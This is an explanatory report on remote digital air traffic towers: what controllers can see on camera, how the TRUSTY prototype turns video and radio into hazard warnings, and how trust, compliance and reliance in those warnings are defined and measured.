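# Trust in AI warnings at remote digital towers: what controllers see on camera, how warnings are made, and whether controllers act on them

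## What a remote digital tower is, and what it means to trust one

A remote digital tower is a facility that provides aerodrome control from camera images and other data instead of a direct view of the airfield. Air traffic controllers sit in front of screens, sometimes a few hundred metres from the runway and sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, and give pilots the same service as colleagues behind the windows of a conventional tower. The idea began with small airfields, where a tower and its staff cost more than a handful of daily flights can support, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Delivering air traffic services remotely*. (The Joint Undertaking is the European Union's partnership with industry for air traffic research.)

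Japan has provided flight information to airfields from a distance since 1974, at first with only a limited picture. The first remote service to fully meet the international requirements for a control tower was approved in Sweden in April 2015, according to CANSO's *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023), a handbook from the trade association of air navigation providers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the Swedish centre at Sundsvall opened in 2014. Norway now serves 14 airfields from one centre in Bodø, and the first two American sites, in Florida and Alaska, have gone live, according to AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026).

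Once the view of the airfield is a video stream, software can process it too. Developers have begun to add AI that searches the images, and sometimes the radar data, for hazards such as a vehicle on the runway, and then warns the controller. How much controllers should rely on these warnings is a separate question from how much they do, but both depend on what the job involves and what other information the controller has.

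### The controller's task

International rules from the United Nations' civil aviation agency (ICAO, 2018) require aerodrome controllers to keep a continuous watch on all flights at and near the airfield, and on vehicles and people on the manoeuvring area (the runways and taxiways, but not the parking aprons). They may watch through a window or through a camera system that the responsible authority has approved for this purpose.

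Most of the work concerns the runway. Before clearing an aircraft to land, a controller checks that the runway is empty and that nothing is about to enter it. She also decides whether a departure fits in ahead of an arrival, when a snow plough may cross, and where a taxiing aircraft has to stop and wait. This can be difficult even when traffic is light. Where no taxiway runs alongside the runway, aircraft taxi on the runway itself and occupy it for longer. Simulations for the Norwegian centre also showed that light aircraft need closer watching than scheduled flights, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers*.

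The rest is scanning for things in the wrong place. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, describes this visual work in detail in its *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023). Animals, flocks of birds and stray vehicles can all count as obstructions on a runway. A controller who sees an aircraft approaching with its landing gear up, or trailing smoke, must tell the crew without delay. She also watches the weather for fog patches or a thundercloud building beyond the end of the runway.

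EASA distinguishes between detecting an object (seeing that something is there), recognising it (telling what kind of thing it is) and identifying it (knowing which particular aircraft or vehicle it is). A controller may detect a dark shape at the far end of the runway and recognise it as a fuel truck, but still not know whose truck it is or whether anyone gave it permission to be there. The same distinctions apply to automatic warnings. Software can detect movement without recognising a hazard, and a correctly recognised truck is a hazard only if it should not be on the runway at that moment.

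### What the controller works with

The main view usually comes from fixed cameras on a mast, and the system joins their pictures into a panorama. According to CANSO, many sites squeeze a full 360-degree view onto screens that span 180 or 220 degrees around the desk. Directions on the screen therefore do not match directions on the ground. A large airfield may need cameras in several places and a video wall that shows their views side by side. Some sites add cameras at trouble spots, such as a holding point hidden behind a hangar, or infrared cameras for use at night.

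A steerable zoom camera replaces binoculars. The controller can point it manually or send it to a stored position such as the runway threshold, and some versions sweep the runway automatically or follow a moving object. The airfield usually also has a signalling lamp, which the controller operates remotely if an aircraft's radio fails.

Microphones can relay the sound of the airfield to the remote tower. EASA lets each site decide whether to use them, because practice varies among conventional towers. At a quiet airfield, engine noise may be the first sign of an aircraft outside the camera view, while many busy towers insulate their cabs against noise.

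Even in a conventional tower, controllers get much of their information from sources other than the window. Pilots and drivers report their positions and intentions by radio. Flight plans and electronic flight strips, which replace the paper strips used to track each aircraft, show which aircraft are due and what clearance each has. Sensors measure wind, air pressure and visibility. The desk also has controls for the runway lights and navigation aids. Some sites also have a radar picture of the air, the ground or both. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the Bodø workstations combine the traffic display, flight strips and weather on a single screen beside the camera view.

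A remote tower receives all of this over a data link, except what is stored locally, so it depends on that link in a way a conventional tower does not. EASA recommends two physically separate connections to the airfield and a third, independent one for the emergency radio.

### Single, multiple and contingency use

In single use, a workplace's screens serve one airfield at a time. A remote tower centre houses several of these workplaces, so it is easily mistaken for a multiple remote tower. The Swedish centres at Sundsvall and Stockholm each serve four airfields, but each workplace connects to only one of them.

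A multiple remote tower lets one controller serve two or more airfields at the same time. EASA knew of none in operation in 2023, but on 10 February 2026 Avinor, Norway's airport operator, began a trial with four pairs of airfields, due to run until the end of September, according to its *Digital towers* page. The trial's staff in Bodø are flight information officers, who tell pilots about traffic and conditions but do not issue clearances, so the trial is weaker evidence about controllers than its name suggests.

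EASA notes that in European validation exercises, total traffic and its complexity generally affected workload more than the number of airfields did. But a controller responsible for two airfields cannot watch both runways at once. A warning about one airfield is most useful when she is watching the other, which is also when she is least likely to notice a hazard the system has missed.

A contingency tower replaces the conventional tower when it is out of action, for instance during a refurbishment or after a fire. EASA advises providers to make the backup resemble the main tower, to mount its cameras away from the tower building in case that building has failed, and to consider carefully before adding tools that the main tower lacks. The last point matters for AI warnings because controllers who used them only in an emergency would have had no chance to learn in routine work when the warnings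 go wrong.

Some conventional towers use many of the same cameras and displays to cover blind spots. EASA still classes them as conventional because their controllers work mainly by looking out of the window.

### More than video and a warning

Some accounts make a remote tower sound much more limited than this. MDU's *TRUSTY*, a project page from Mälardalen University in Sweden, contrasts a real tower, where staff can see the taxiway and runway, with a remote one that "only provides such information through video transmission with a warning" and an explanation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking funded the TRUSTY research project from September 2023 to February 2026; the partners were Mälardalen, the consultancy Deep Blue, the French civil aviation school ENAC and Sapienza University of Rome, as listed in Sapienza's *TRUSTY*. The project aimed to build AI that warns of birds, drones and intruders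 on taxiways and of aircraft misaligned with the runway on approach, and that adapts its explanations to the controller's state of mind, according to the EU's project record, CORDIS's *Trustworthy and transparent AI for remote digital towers*.

The sentence is wrong about working remote towers, though it reasonably describes what the project meant to build. It leaves out the radio, the flight data, the weather sensors, the zoom camera and, where there is one, the radar. It also makes the warning sound like part of the basic equipment. ICAO asks that a camera system be reliable and have a backup, but its provisions for such systems do not require automatic warnings. The European research programme sorted the equipment into basic and advanced features. The basic set consists of the main camera view and the zoom function, on top of the radio and other systems that any tower needs. EASA reports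 that, in the trials, this set was sufficient for airfields with little traffic.

A controller at a working site who doubts a warning can call the driver on the radio, look at the radar or zoom in. Participants in an experiment who have only the video and the warning can't make these checks, so they may rely on the warning more, or dismiss it sooner, than they would at work.

Remote towers routinely use a panorama, a zoom camera, radio, and flight data and weather displays, and Avinor also installs microphones at its airfields. Infrared cameras, labels drawn over the picture and visual tracking are optional. Visual tracking software puts a frame around anything that moves. A European technical standard covers it, and EASA reports that trials found it useful for noticing birds. It frames a taxiing airliner as readily as a deer, and the controller decides which is a problem. CANSO cautioned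 in 2023 that some enhanced features were in the first phases of development and that their benefits and technical requirements were not yet settled. Software that itself judges that something is a hazard and explains why, which TRUSTY investigated, is still at the research stage.

### Trust and the terms around it

EASA calls the confidence and trust of staff vitally important to introducing remote towers, but it does not define trust, and it is referring to trust in the whole system. A controller can trust the pictures but not the warnings, or the reverse, so it helps to specify which part of the system is trusted.

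The usual starting point is *Trust in Automation* by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. In a tower, trust is the controller's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on, given how well it performs in the conditions of use.

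An invented case shows the difference. An airfield has one runway and a system that sounds a warning when a vehicle is on the runway without permission. In tests, the system caught 98% of them in daylight and 70% at dusk. It is now dusk, an aircraft is two minutes from landing, and a maintenance van has driven onto the far end of the runway.

This system is much more trustworthy at noon than at dusk, so no single figure can describe its trustworthiness. A controller's trust is calibrated if it matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. If she has worked only day shifts and has seen the system catch every stray vehicle for a year, her trust rests on good evidence, but it will be too high at dusk. Lee and See call this overtrust, and they call the opposite error distrust. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows changes in capability. A controller who trusts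 the system moderately at all hours has poor resolution, because even if her trust is right on average, it is too low at noon and too high at dusk.

Suppose the warning sounds. Compliance means acting as the warning calls for. If local procedure is to send the aircraft around, she complies by telling the pilot to break off the landing and climb away; if procedure is to check with the zoom camera first, then checking is compliance. Now suppose that the van is one of the 30 in 100 that the system misses. No warning sounds, the controller takes the silence to mean that the runway is clear, and she clears the aircraft to land without scanning the runway herself. That is reliance: assuming that all is well while the system stays silent. (Lee and See use the word more broadly, for any dependence on automation. The narrower sense is the useful one for warnings, because false alarms and missed hazards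 need not affect the two behaviours in the same way.)

At the end of the month, the controller says on a questionnaire that she likes the system and wants to keep it. This is acceptance, the willingness to have and use the system. She might say so because it has made her evenings less tiring, even if she has never acted on a warning.

None of these can substitute for another. A controller who thinks most dusk warnings are false may still sensibly obey every one, because sending an aircraft around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while a collision could kill people. Her compliance therefore doesn't prove that she trusts the warnings. She may also trust the system but be unable to rely on it, because a rule requires a visual scan before each landing clearance.

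In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named three ways this goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when the controller skips her scan at dusk. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause, as when a controller turns the sound down after a week of warnings about gulls. Abuse is when managers or designers automate a task without properly considering the effect on the person left in charge. An example would be a provider that gave one controller a second airfield because of the warning system, without checking whether she could still catch hazards the system missed.

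Researchers usually measure acceptance, and often trust, with questionnaires. Compliance and reliance are behaviours, so researchers have to observe them. Compliance is easier to observe because they can watch whether a controller responds to a warning with a radio call, a glance at the zoom camera, or nothing. Reliance is harder because a controller who has skipped her scan of the runway may be sitting in the same position and looking at the same screen as one who has just finished it. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs eye-tracking or a hazard that the warning system is deliberately made to miss.

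## What controllers can and cannot see on camera

A controller at a window sees the airfield directly. In a remote tower, cameras capture the view as pixels and frames, software compresses them for the data link, and screens display the scene, usually smaller than life size. Some detail is lost at each step. At some steps, engineers can also add things a controller wouldn't have at a window, such as magnification or a view behind a hangar.

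### Resolution

How large an object looks depends on its size *s* and its distance *d*. The angle it covers is

θ = 2 arctan(*s* / 2*d*) ≈ 3,438 × *s* / *d* arcminutes,

where an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree. People with normal eyesight can just separate details about 1 arcminute apart. A bird 0.3 m across covers 1.03 arcminutes at 1 km, which is roughly that limit.

A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 40 degrees gives 40 × 60 / 1,920 = 1.25 arcminutes per pixel. The bird fills about 0.8 of a pixel, so the pixel mixes its colour with that of the ground around it. A grey gull on grey concrete will probably be invisible, though a bright lamp much smaller than a pixel can still show up well against the dark. With 3,840 pixels across the same 40 degrees, each pixel covers 0.625 arcminutes and the bird fills about 1.6 pixels. A vehicle 2 m across at the same distance covers 6.9 arcminutes,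 or 5.5 pixels on the first camera and 11 on the second.

Whether that is enough depends on the task. *Assessment of visual cues by tower controllers* (Van Schaik, Roessingh and colleagues, 2010) calculates how many pixels per degree a remote tower needs. Its rules require an object to be about 1.4 pixels across for detection and 8 for recognition. By these rules, a controller can detect a vehicle on the runway at 1 km with the 1,920-pixel camera but needs the 3,840-pixel camera to recognize it as a vehicle. The bird is barely detectable with the sharper camera and far too small to recognize with either.

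The same researchers asked seven controllers what they need to see for safety, and from how far away. Vehicles, animals and aircraft lining up on the runway were among the most important things to detect. Combining the answers with typical object sizes gave these requirements:

| Object and distance | Pixels per degree to detect | Pixels per degree to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 1,700 m | 21 | 118 |
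| Animal such as a deer or dog, 1,500 m | 37 | 210 |
| Large bird such as a goose, 1,500 m | 51 | 289 |

Systems of the time offered 30 to 40 pixels per degree, enough to detect a vehicle easily but an animal only barely. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that this was sufficient to detect the most important features, which seems slightly optimistic given the figure for the goose. The 1,920-pixel camera in the example has 48 pixels per degree and the 3,840-pixel one has 96, so newer equipment has enough resolution for detection but not for recognition. All of these requirements come from controllers' estimates and calculation, apply to clear daylight, and leave out contrast. Controllers looking through a tower window also have limits, since recognising a goose at 1,500 m is at the edge of what unaided eyes can do, and they use binoculars for such things.

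### Glare, seams and compression

A camera can record only a limited span of brightness in one exposure, called its dynamic range. If a low sun is behind the runway, a setting that suits the sky turns the shaded ground black, and one that suits the ground washes out the sky. *Real-time processing of high-resolution video and 3D model-based tracking* (Barrowclough, Briseid and colleagues, 2019) explains that remote towers therefore usually adjust each camera separately. As a result, a controller who turns away from the sun on the screens does not have to wait for her eyes to adapt, as she would at a window.

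The drawback is a visible seam wherever two pictures with different exposures meet. Barrowclough and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF wrote software that compares a narrow strip on either side of each seam and shifts the colours of both pictures towards a common value. Early versions flickered when an object crossed from one picture to the next, because its colours dominated the strip. The team then excluded moving pixels from the calculation and smoothed the correction over time. This makes the panorama look continuous, but it can't recover a vehicle that glare hid from the camera.

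The setup had up to 14 cameras and handled more than 25 million pixels 30 times a second. At 24 bits per pixel, that would be about 18 gigabits per second without compression. Compression software removes most of this data by discarding fine texture and faint differences in brightness. This is acceptable for television, but a distant bird on an airfield appears only as a faint difference in brightness, so compression can erase it. A camera's pixel count is therefore an upper limit on the detail that reaches the controller.

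### The screen and the loss of depth

Showing a wide view on a narrower arc of screens makes everything in it look smaller. If a 360-degree view of the airfield fills 220 degrees of screen, a gap between two aircraft looks about 40% narrower than it would from a tower window.

Before buying its screens, Ports of Jersey, which runs the airport on the Channel Island, worked with human factors specialists from Cranfield University to test whether larger ones would help. Fifteen controllers wore eye-trackers while they searched for objects on screen. They preferred larger screens, but the study recommended a size that surprised the team, which had expected bigger to be better, according to International Airport Review's *Visualising the sky better at Jersey Airport's remote air traffic control tower*. Controllers' preferences are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how quickly they find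 things.

Video also lacks depth information. The lack of stereoscopic vision is only a small part of this loss, because a person's eyes are about 6.5 cm apart and their lines of sight to an aircraft 1 km away differ by only 0.2 arcminutes. Losing the ability to change viewpoint matters more. Controllers in a conventional tower can walk around the cab to improve their view, but CANSO notes that a remote tower can offer this only if it has suitably placed cameras.

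It is difficult to judge how far away something is from any tower. For a camera on a 20 m mast, one pixel of 1.25 arcminutes covers about 18 m of ground along the line of sight at a distance of 1 km, so a truck waiting short of the runway can look almost the same as one that has rolled a few metres too far. The unaided eye at the same height is only slightly better, at about 15 m.

Software can restore some of the missing information. Barrowclough and colleagues matched fixed cameras to a three-dimensional model of the terrain at Sundsvall, so that each pixel showing the ground had a known distance. They could then plot vehicles and aircraft on a small map beside the picture. The method works only for things on the ground. It can't give the distance to a bird in the air, because the same pixel could show a small bird nearby or a large one far away.

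### Frame rate and delay

Controllers use movement as well as shape. For example, seeing how quickly a landing aircraft slows down helps a controller judge whether the runway will be free for the next one. Ellis and Liston (2010) studied this cue in *Visual Features Involving Motion Seen from Airport Control Towers*. Video shows smooth movement as a series of jumps. An aircraft touching down at 70 m/s moves almost 12 m between frames at 6 frames per second and about 3 m at 24 frames per second.

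In *Videopanorama Frame Rate Requirements Derived from Visual Discrimination of Deceleration*, Fürstenau and Ellis (2015) tested how much frame rate matters, using a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Thirteen tower controllers each watched 60 landings by an Airbus A319 and pressed a key as soon as they could tell whether it would stop before the end of the runway. It stopped in time in 20 of the landings. Each of three groups of controllers saw the landings at a different frame rate.

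| Frames per second | Stopping aircraft wrongly judged to overrun | Overrunning aircraft wrongly judged to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 14% |
| 12 | 45% | 11% |
| 24 | 22% | 6% |

At the two lower rates, controllers said that the aircraft seemed to move "too fast", which fits their tendency to predict an overrun. The jumps are a more likely cause than the panorama's compression of 180 degrees into about 120, which alone should have made the movement across the screen slower.

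Fürstenau and Ellis extended the trend and estimated that errors would level off above 30 frames per second. Most of their methods gave 35 to 40, and one gave more than 40. They had no data above 24 and said a firm recommendation would need further experiments. The groups had only four or five controllers each, so differences between people could account for part of the effect. The error rates don't show how often an overrun would surprise controllers at work, because two thirds of the simulated landings ended in one and real overruns are rare.

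A later DLR experiment gave less reason for concern about low frame rates. In *Effects of Lower Frame Rates in a Remote Tower Environment*, Jakobi and Hagl (2018) showed seven controllers recordings of real traffic at Braunschweig at 2, 5, 10 and 15 frames per second. Frame rate did not affect the distance at which they first saw an approaching aircraft or lost sight of a departing one, though Jakobi and Hagl warned that learning effects may have influenced the results for approaches. Low frame rates did not cause physical discomfort either. The controllers agreed that they could control the traffic at 5 frames per second or more, but not at 2.

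Flashing lights were the exception. Controllers checked five vehicle lights, giving 35 answers at each frame rate. They could see the flashing properly in 6 cases at 2 frames per second, 28 at 5 and 30 at 15. At 2 frames per second, the pictures are half a second apart, so a flash can start and end between them without being recorded. *Which minimum Video Frame Rate is needed in a Remote Tower* (Jakobi and Hagl, 2022), a later book chapter, states in its abstract that lower rates did not impair visual detection. That is true of detection range but not of these lights, which are there to make vehicles conspicuous.

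The two experiments are consistent with each other. An aircraft on a distant approach barely moves on the screen, so a few frames per second are enough to find it, but judging how fast an aircraft is slowing down requires comparing its speed from moment to moment. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) surveyed more than 50 studies from many fields and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames per second for many tasks. But in the landing experiment, controllers still misjudged more than a fifth of stopping aircraft at 24 frames per second. When DLR began its later tests in 2017, systems on the market ran at 5 to 30 frames per second, according to remote-tower.eu's *What is a reasonable Video Update Rate for Remote Tower Control?* Neither DLR experiment tested the top of that range.

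Even a smooth picture can be late. On DLR's early test system at Braunschweig, a picture took about a quarter of a second to get from the camera to the screen. With that delay, an aircraft touching down is about 18 m further along than it appears. This hardly matters to a controller who needs ten seconds to judge whether the aircraft will stop, but it is more of a nuisance when she steers a zoom camera by hand, because she sees each movement late and may overshoot.

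### The same aircraft by window and by video

The most direct comparison took place at Erfurt-Weimar airport in Germany in July 2012. Eight controllers from DFS, the German air navigation provider, worked in pairs. In each pair, one sat in the tower and the other in a room on the ground floor with a 200-degree panorama, a zoom camera, radar, flight plans and weather data. Both watched the same DLR test aircraft fly circuits and answered the same questions at the same time, while another controller handled the traffic. After about 140 minutes they swapped places.

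*Model-Based Analysis of Two-Alternative Decision Errors in a Videopanorama-Based Remote Tower* (Fürstenau, Mittendorf and Friedrich, 2014) analyses controllers' answers to five yes-or-no questions. Controllers sometimes did not answer in the time allowed, and the result depends heavily on how one counts these cases. In each cell below, the first figure is how often controllers said yes when the correct answer was yes, and the second is how often they said yes when it was no.

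| Question | Window, non-answers left out | Video, non-answers left out | Window, non-answers as errors | Video, non-answers as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it rocking its wings? | 92% / 8% | 93% / 11% | 81% / 20% | 60% / 39% |
| Is it changing altitude? | 80% / 3% | 73% / 3% | 77% / 12% | 70% / 6% |
| Are its landing lights off? | 94% / 25% | 92% / 63% | 94% / 28% | 65% / 72% |
| Is it on the glide path? | 90% / 32% | 92% / 22% | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% |
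| Is its landing gear down? | 98% / 6% | 98% / 7% | 91% / 22% | 77% / 37% |

If non-answers are left out, controllers do about as well on video as at the window on everything except the landing lights. They do clearly worse on video on the three questions they could answer only by looking if non-answers count as errors. The two questions about height show no significant difference under either method, because controllers in both places could read the altitude from the radar.

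Fürstenau and colleagues preferred the stricter count because controllers are trained not to commit themselves until they are sure. Even when they treated half of the non-answers as correct, the deficit on the three visual questions remained. Still, a non-answer is less dangerous than a wrong answer, because a controller who can't tell whether the wheels are down can ask the pilot, while one who wrongly believes they are down has no reason to.

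The equipment explains much of the difference. Each pixel of the panorama covered about 2 arcminutes, twice the smallest angle the eye can resolve. The researchers calculated that the wheels would not be visible on it until the aircraft was within 500 m, so the controllers first had to find the aircraft with the zoom camera. They had ten seconds for the landing-gear question and took an average of 9.2 by video and 8.1 through the window. The landing lights took 95 seconds by video and 27 through the window, and some controllers who had seen no lights after about ten seconds guessed that they were off. Fürstenau and colleagues suspected that time pressure caused some of the errors, but had not designed the trial to test this and called for experiments that would.

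Friedrich and Möhlenbrink (2013), in *Which data provide the best insight?*, analysed the same trial but counted only cases in which both controllers answered. Controllers answered correctly about the landing gear 94% of the time from the window and 95% by video, but about the lights only 83% and 44% of the time. The question about the lights was a confusing double negative, and the lights were hard to make out on this aircraft, but both controllers faced these problems. All eight controllers at the window also correctly described signs about 0.7 m wide on the apron from 1,000 m, compared with six of the eight using video. Those six relied on the zoom camera because the panorama was too coarse to show the symbols at any distance.

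Friedrich and Möhlenbrink judged that the remote tower had met their standard for safety-related manoeuvres, because two of the three they examined showed no significant difference. With eight participants, that is weak evidence that the two views are equally good. On average, the controllers disagreed that they could handle traffic at least as safely from the remote position, rating the statement 2.25 on a scale from 1 (total disagreement) to 6 (total agreement). They complained about the quality of the panorama and about a zoom camera that shook in the wind. They had worked in conventional towers for an average of ten years but had only 30 minutes of training with the zoom camera. The trial therefore shows how well controllers who were new to the remote tower did with 2012 equipment, and experienced staff with sharper cameras may well do better.

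### Where cameras do better

The zoom camera at Erfurt was slow, but it could show more detail than the naked eye can see. It matched normal eyesight at a magnification of 4 and went up to 16. At 16, each pixel would cover about a quarter of an arcminute, so the 0.3 m bird at 1 km would be about four pixels wide. The view at that setting is only 3 degrees across, so the controller has to know where to look and sees little else while zoomed in. Binoculars have the same drawback, but a controller can put them down faster than she can steer a camera back.

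Cameras could help most at night. The seven controllers whom van Schaik and colleagues surveyed agreed that on a dark airfield they could see only objects that carried lights. A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so a deer or a person on the runway can stand out without lights. It helps less with a piece of metal at the same temperature as the asphalt, and it doesn't show the colours or painted markings that help to identify an aircraft.

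Cameras have more difficulty in fog. CANSO's *How to improve aviation efficiency through remote and digital tower* (2021) lists image filters that make the picture clearer in poor visibility, but a filter can only strengthen contrast that reached the lens. In 2018, while preparing a remote tower for London City Airport, the British air navigation provider NATS said that in fog its controllers would switch to low visibility procedures with radar and radio, as they did in the conventional tower. It described infrared as a future possibility. CANSO said in 2023 that no one had yet tested whether digital tower technology could justify lower visibility limits or closer spacing between aircraft.

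Cameras can also show areas that controllers cannot see from a tower. A conventional tower stands in one place, and new buildings may block parts of its view. An extra camera costs far less than a new tower and can stand close to the area that is hard to see, which also improves resolution. At 250 m, the bird that filled 0.8 of a pixel fills more than three pixels. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), engineers in the European research programme placed pictures from extra cameras inside the panorama so that controllers would not have to search a separate screen for them.

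Labels drawn over the picture help controllers identify aircraft, which is hard to do by eye at any distance. If the system prints an aircraft's callsign from radar next to it, the controller no longer has to recognise the aircraft from its shape. NATS points out that she also spends less time looking down at other displays. But surveillance systems may update only one to four times a second. At one update per second, the label of a landing aircraft can trail it by up to 70 m. An unlabelled part of the picture is also not necessarily empty, because a deer, for example, has no transponder to supply a label.

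The case for cameras is strong in principle, but it rests mostly on physics and on descriptions by providers and suppliers with a stake in the technology. The Erfurt trial measured what controllers see less well on camera, and a fair test of what they see better would put unlit animals on a runway at night and compare how many of the animals controllers found from each position.

### When the picture freezes or fails

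According to the same CANSO material, a camera may drop out, a screen may freeze, or the image may become blurred or delayed. A frozen screen is more dangerous than a black one. The controller notices a black screen at once but may miss a frozen one, because a quiet airfield looks much the same from one minute to the next. If the picture stops just before a van drives onto the runway, the controller still sees an empty runway, and any warning software that receives the same images may not detect the van either.

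A controller might notice that the image has frozen because a flashing beacon has stopped or the windsock no longer moves, but she should not have to depend on this. The system can stamp each frame with the time at the camera, then blank the screen or mark the picture as invalid if the newest frame is too old. A clock drawn by the display computer would not work, because it would keep running over a frozen image. Blur is harder to detect automatically, since fog and a dirty lens can look alike.

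Somebody must also know which part has failed. The SESAR Joint Undertaking report notes that supervising a remote tower differs from supervising other air traffic systems because some of the equipment is at the airfield. A controller hundreds of kilometres away can't inspect a camera directly to see whether its lens has iced over.

For London City, NATS planned three independent data links on separate routes. If a fixed camera failed, a zoom camera could cover its sector immediately, but would not be available for its usual work while doing so. Replacing the failed camera would take about 15 minutes. If all the pictures were lost, controllers would continue under low visibility procedures, using radar, radio and flight strips.

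Many small airfields have no radar to use when the camera picture is lost. Controllers must then rely on pilots to report their positions, and often only one aircraft can move at a time, as van Schaik and colleagues describe for fog. Losing the picture is therefore most disruptive at the quiet airfields that remote towers were invented to serve.

Functions added to the video can fail while the picture keeps working. Barrowclough and colleagues designed their software so that a crash in the tracking program would not interrupt the video. This protects the video, which is the more important function, but the picture can look normal after tracking has stopped. The controller then needs a separate indication that tracking is off, because they could otherwise take missing tracking boxes to mean that nothing on the airfield is moving.

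## How video and radio are turned into a warning

Tracking software can put a frame around anything that moves. To give a useful warning, it must also classify the object, place it on the airfield and apply a rule about what belongs there. The TRUSTY project's prototype is a useful example because *A Multimodal Approach for Enhancing Decision Support in Remote Digital Tower* (Ahmed, Barua and colleagues, 2025) includes its algorithm, example rules and test results. The project now calls the software APSARA (AI-Powered Situational Awareness for Remote Airfields). CORDIS describes it as low on the technology readiness level scale, a standard measure of how close a technology is to practical use.

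One part of the prototype searches the airfield video for hazards, and another transcribes pilots' radio calls and sorts them by risk. The prototype is designed to combine the two, for example by checking a vehicle on the runway against the radio log. But Ahmed and colleagues tested the parts separately, and they list a weighted combination as a possible improvement.

### From picture to coloured box

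Many object detectors can find only the classes of object they were trained on. The prototype uses YOLO-World, an "open-vocabulary" detector that takes its list of classes as text. An engineer types words such as "truck" or "bird", and the software converts each word into a list of numbers. The detector converts regions of the picture into the same kind of numbers and reports the regions that closely match a word. The software converts the words only once, in advance, which keeps it fast enough for live video.

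For each object it finds, the detector gives a class, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and the coordinates of a box around the object. The rest of the procedure is simple:

1. Before the video starts, an engineer sets the allowed classes, marks the zones of interest on the picture (runway, taxiway and sky) and chooses a minimum confidence score.
2. The software reads the class, score and box of each object that the detector finds.
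3. It discards the object unless the class is on the list, the score is above the minimum and the object is inside a zone.
4. It draws a red or green box and a label around each object that remains.
5. It saves the coordinates and displays the processed video.

The colour depends on a table of rules. The published examples cover an aircraft that stops on the runway, an aircraft that lands and then stops, birds or drones at the runway threshold, a vehicle, animal or person on the runway, and smoke or fire nearby.

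Suppose a maintenance truck drives onto the runway while an aircraft is on approach, and the minimum confidence is 0.5. (The scores in this example are invented.) In one frame, the detector reports a truck at 0.81, an aeroplane at 0.93 and a bird at 0.32. The software drops the bird because its score is below 0.5. It keeps the truck, which is in the runway zone, and the aeroplane, which is in the sky zone. Under the rule for this event, a vehicle on the runway, moving or not, is dangerous when an aircraft is about to land or take off, so the box around the truck, the aircraft or both turns red. It turns green once the truck has cleared the runway by a safety margin.

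This rule doesn't account for whether the truck has permission to be there, so a routine runway inspection that the controller approved would get the same red box as an intrusion. The rule also doesn't define how close the landing aircraft has to be. The box may turn red minutes before the truck needs to move if any aircraft in the sky zone counts, or too late to be much use if only a very close one does.

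### How well the detector did

Two measures are standard for detectors. Precision is the share of the detector's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

The imaginary warning system's recall, the share of stray vehicles it caught, was 98% in daylight and 70% at dusk. Recall doesn't measure how many of the system's warnings were false, which also depends on how rare hazards are.

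To decide whether a detection is correct, researchers compare the detector's box with one that a person drew. The overlap score, usually called intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and the detector's is one pixel too far left, the score is 90 / 110, or 0.82. The same one-pixel error on a distant vehicle 5.5 pixels across gives a score of 0.69, so it is harder to score well on small objects.

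Ahmed and colleagues tested the detector on one video. People had marked 992 trucks and 1,084 aeroplanes in its frames, and the detector reported 992 and 1,086.

| Minimum overlap score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 95.1% |

The paper's main result is a "mean average precision" of 0.983, which is the mean of the five precision values in the table. The term normally refers to a calculation that tracks how precision changes as the detector accepts less certain findings, then averages the result over the classes. Three of the five values also come from minimum scores of 0.3 or less, at which two boxes of the same size can overlap by less than half and still count as a match. The figure is therefore not comparable with other detectors' scores on standard tests. The mean of the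 rows for 0.5 and 0.75 alone is 0.967, which is still high.

The sample is a bigger problem. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so the roughly 2,000 marked objects may include the same object many times. At 30 frames per second, a single truck would appear 992 times in about 33 seconds. The results also include no birds, drones, animals, people or smoke, although the rules cover all of them.

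The test also scored the boxes but not their colours, so a correctly placed green box around a truck that should have had a red one would count as a success. The paper therefore gives no rate of false alarms or missed hazards for the video warnings, the figures a controller would most need.

Ahmed and colleagues left fog, night and glare for future work. Yet they say in their description of the runway scenario that the approach "ensures accurate detection" in poor lighting and bad weather, a claim the published results don't support.

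### From radio call to risk label

WhisperATC, a version of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser adapted to air traffic recordings, first transcribes the pilot's radio call. The system then picks out key terms such as callsigns, altitudes and situations like "engine failure" or "wind shear" (a sudden change in wind). BERT, a Google language model that is small by current standards, labels the message as high-risk or low-risk, and other software highlights the words that contributed most to the label. Reports of an occupied runway, low fuel or a mechanical failure are high-risk, while a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft lands and takes off again without stopping, is low-risk.

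Recordings of radio traffic at remote towers are scarce, especially for emergencies, so the team used a large language model to write additional messages. Aviation experts and a controller checked them.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

WhisperATC had a word error rate of 25.67%. Ahmed and colleagues consider this acceptable for noisy radio traffic, but how serious an error is depends on which word is wrong. If a pilot says "unable to vacate runway" and the software writes "able to vacate runway", one word in four is wrong, which is close to the prototype's average. The measure counts this error the same as a lost word in "good morning". If each word independently had a 25.67% chance of being wrong, both words of "wind shear" would be correct only about 55% of the time.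 This is a rough guide because real errors cluster in noisy transmissions and unusual words.

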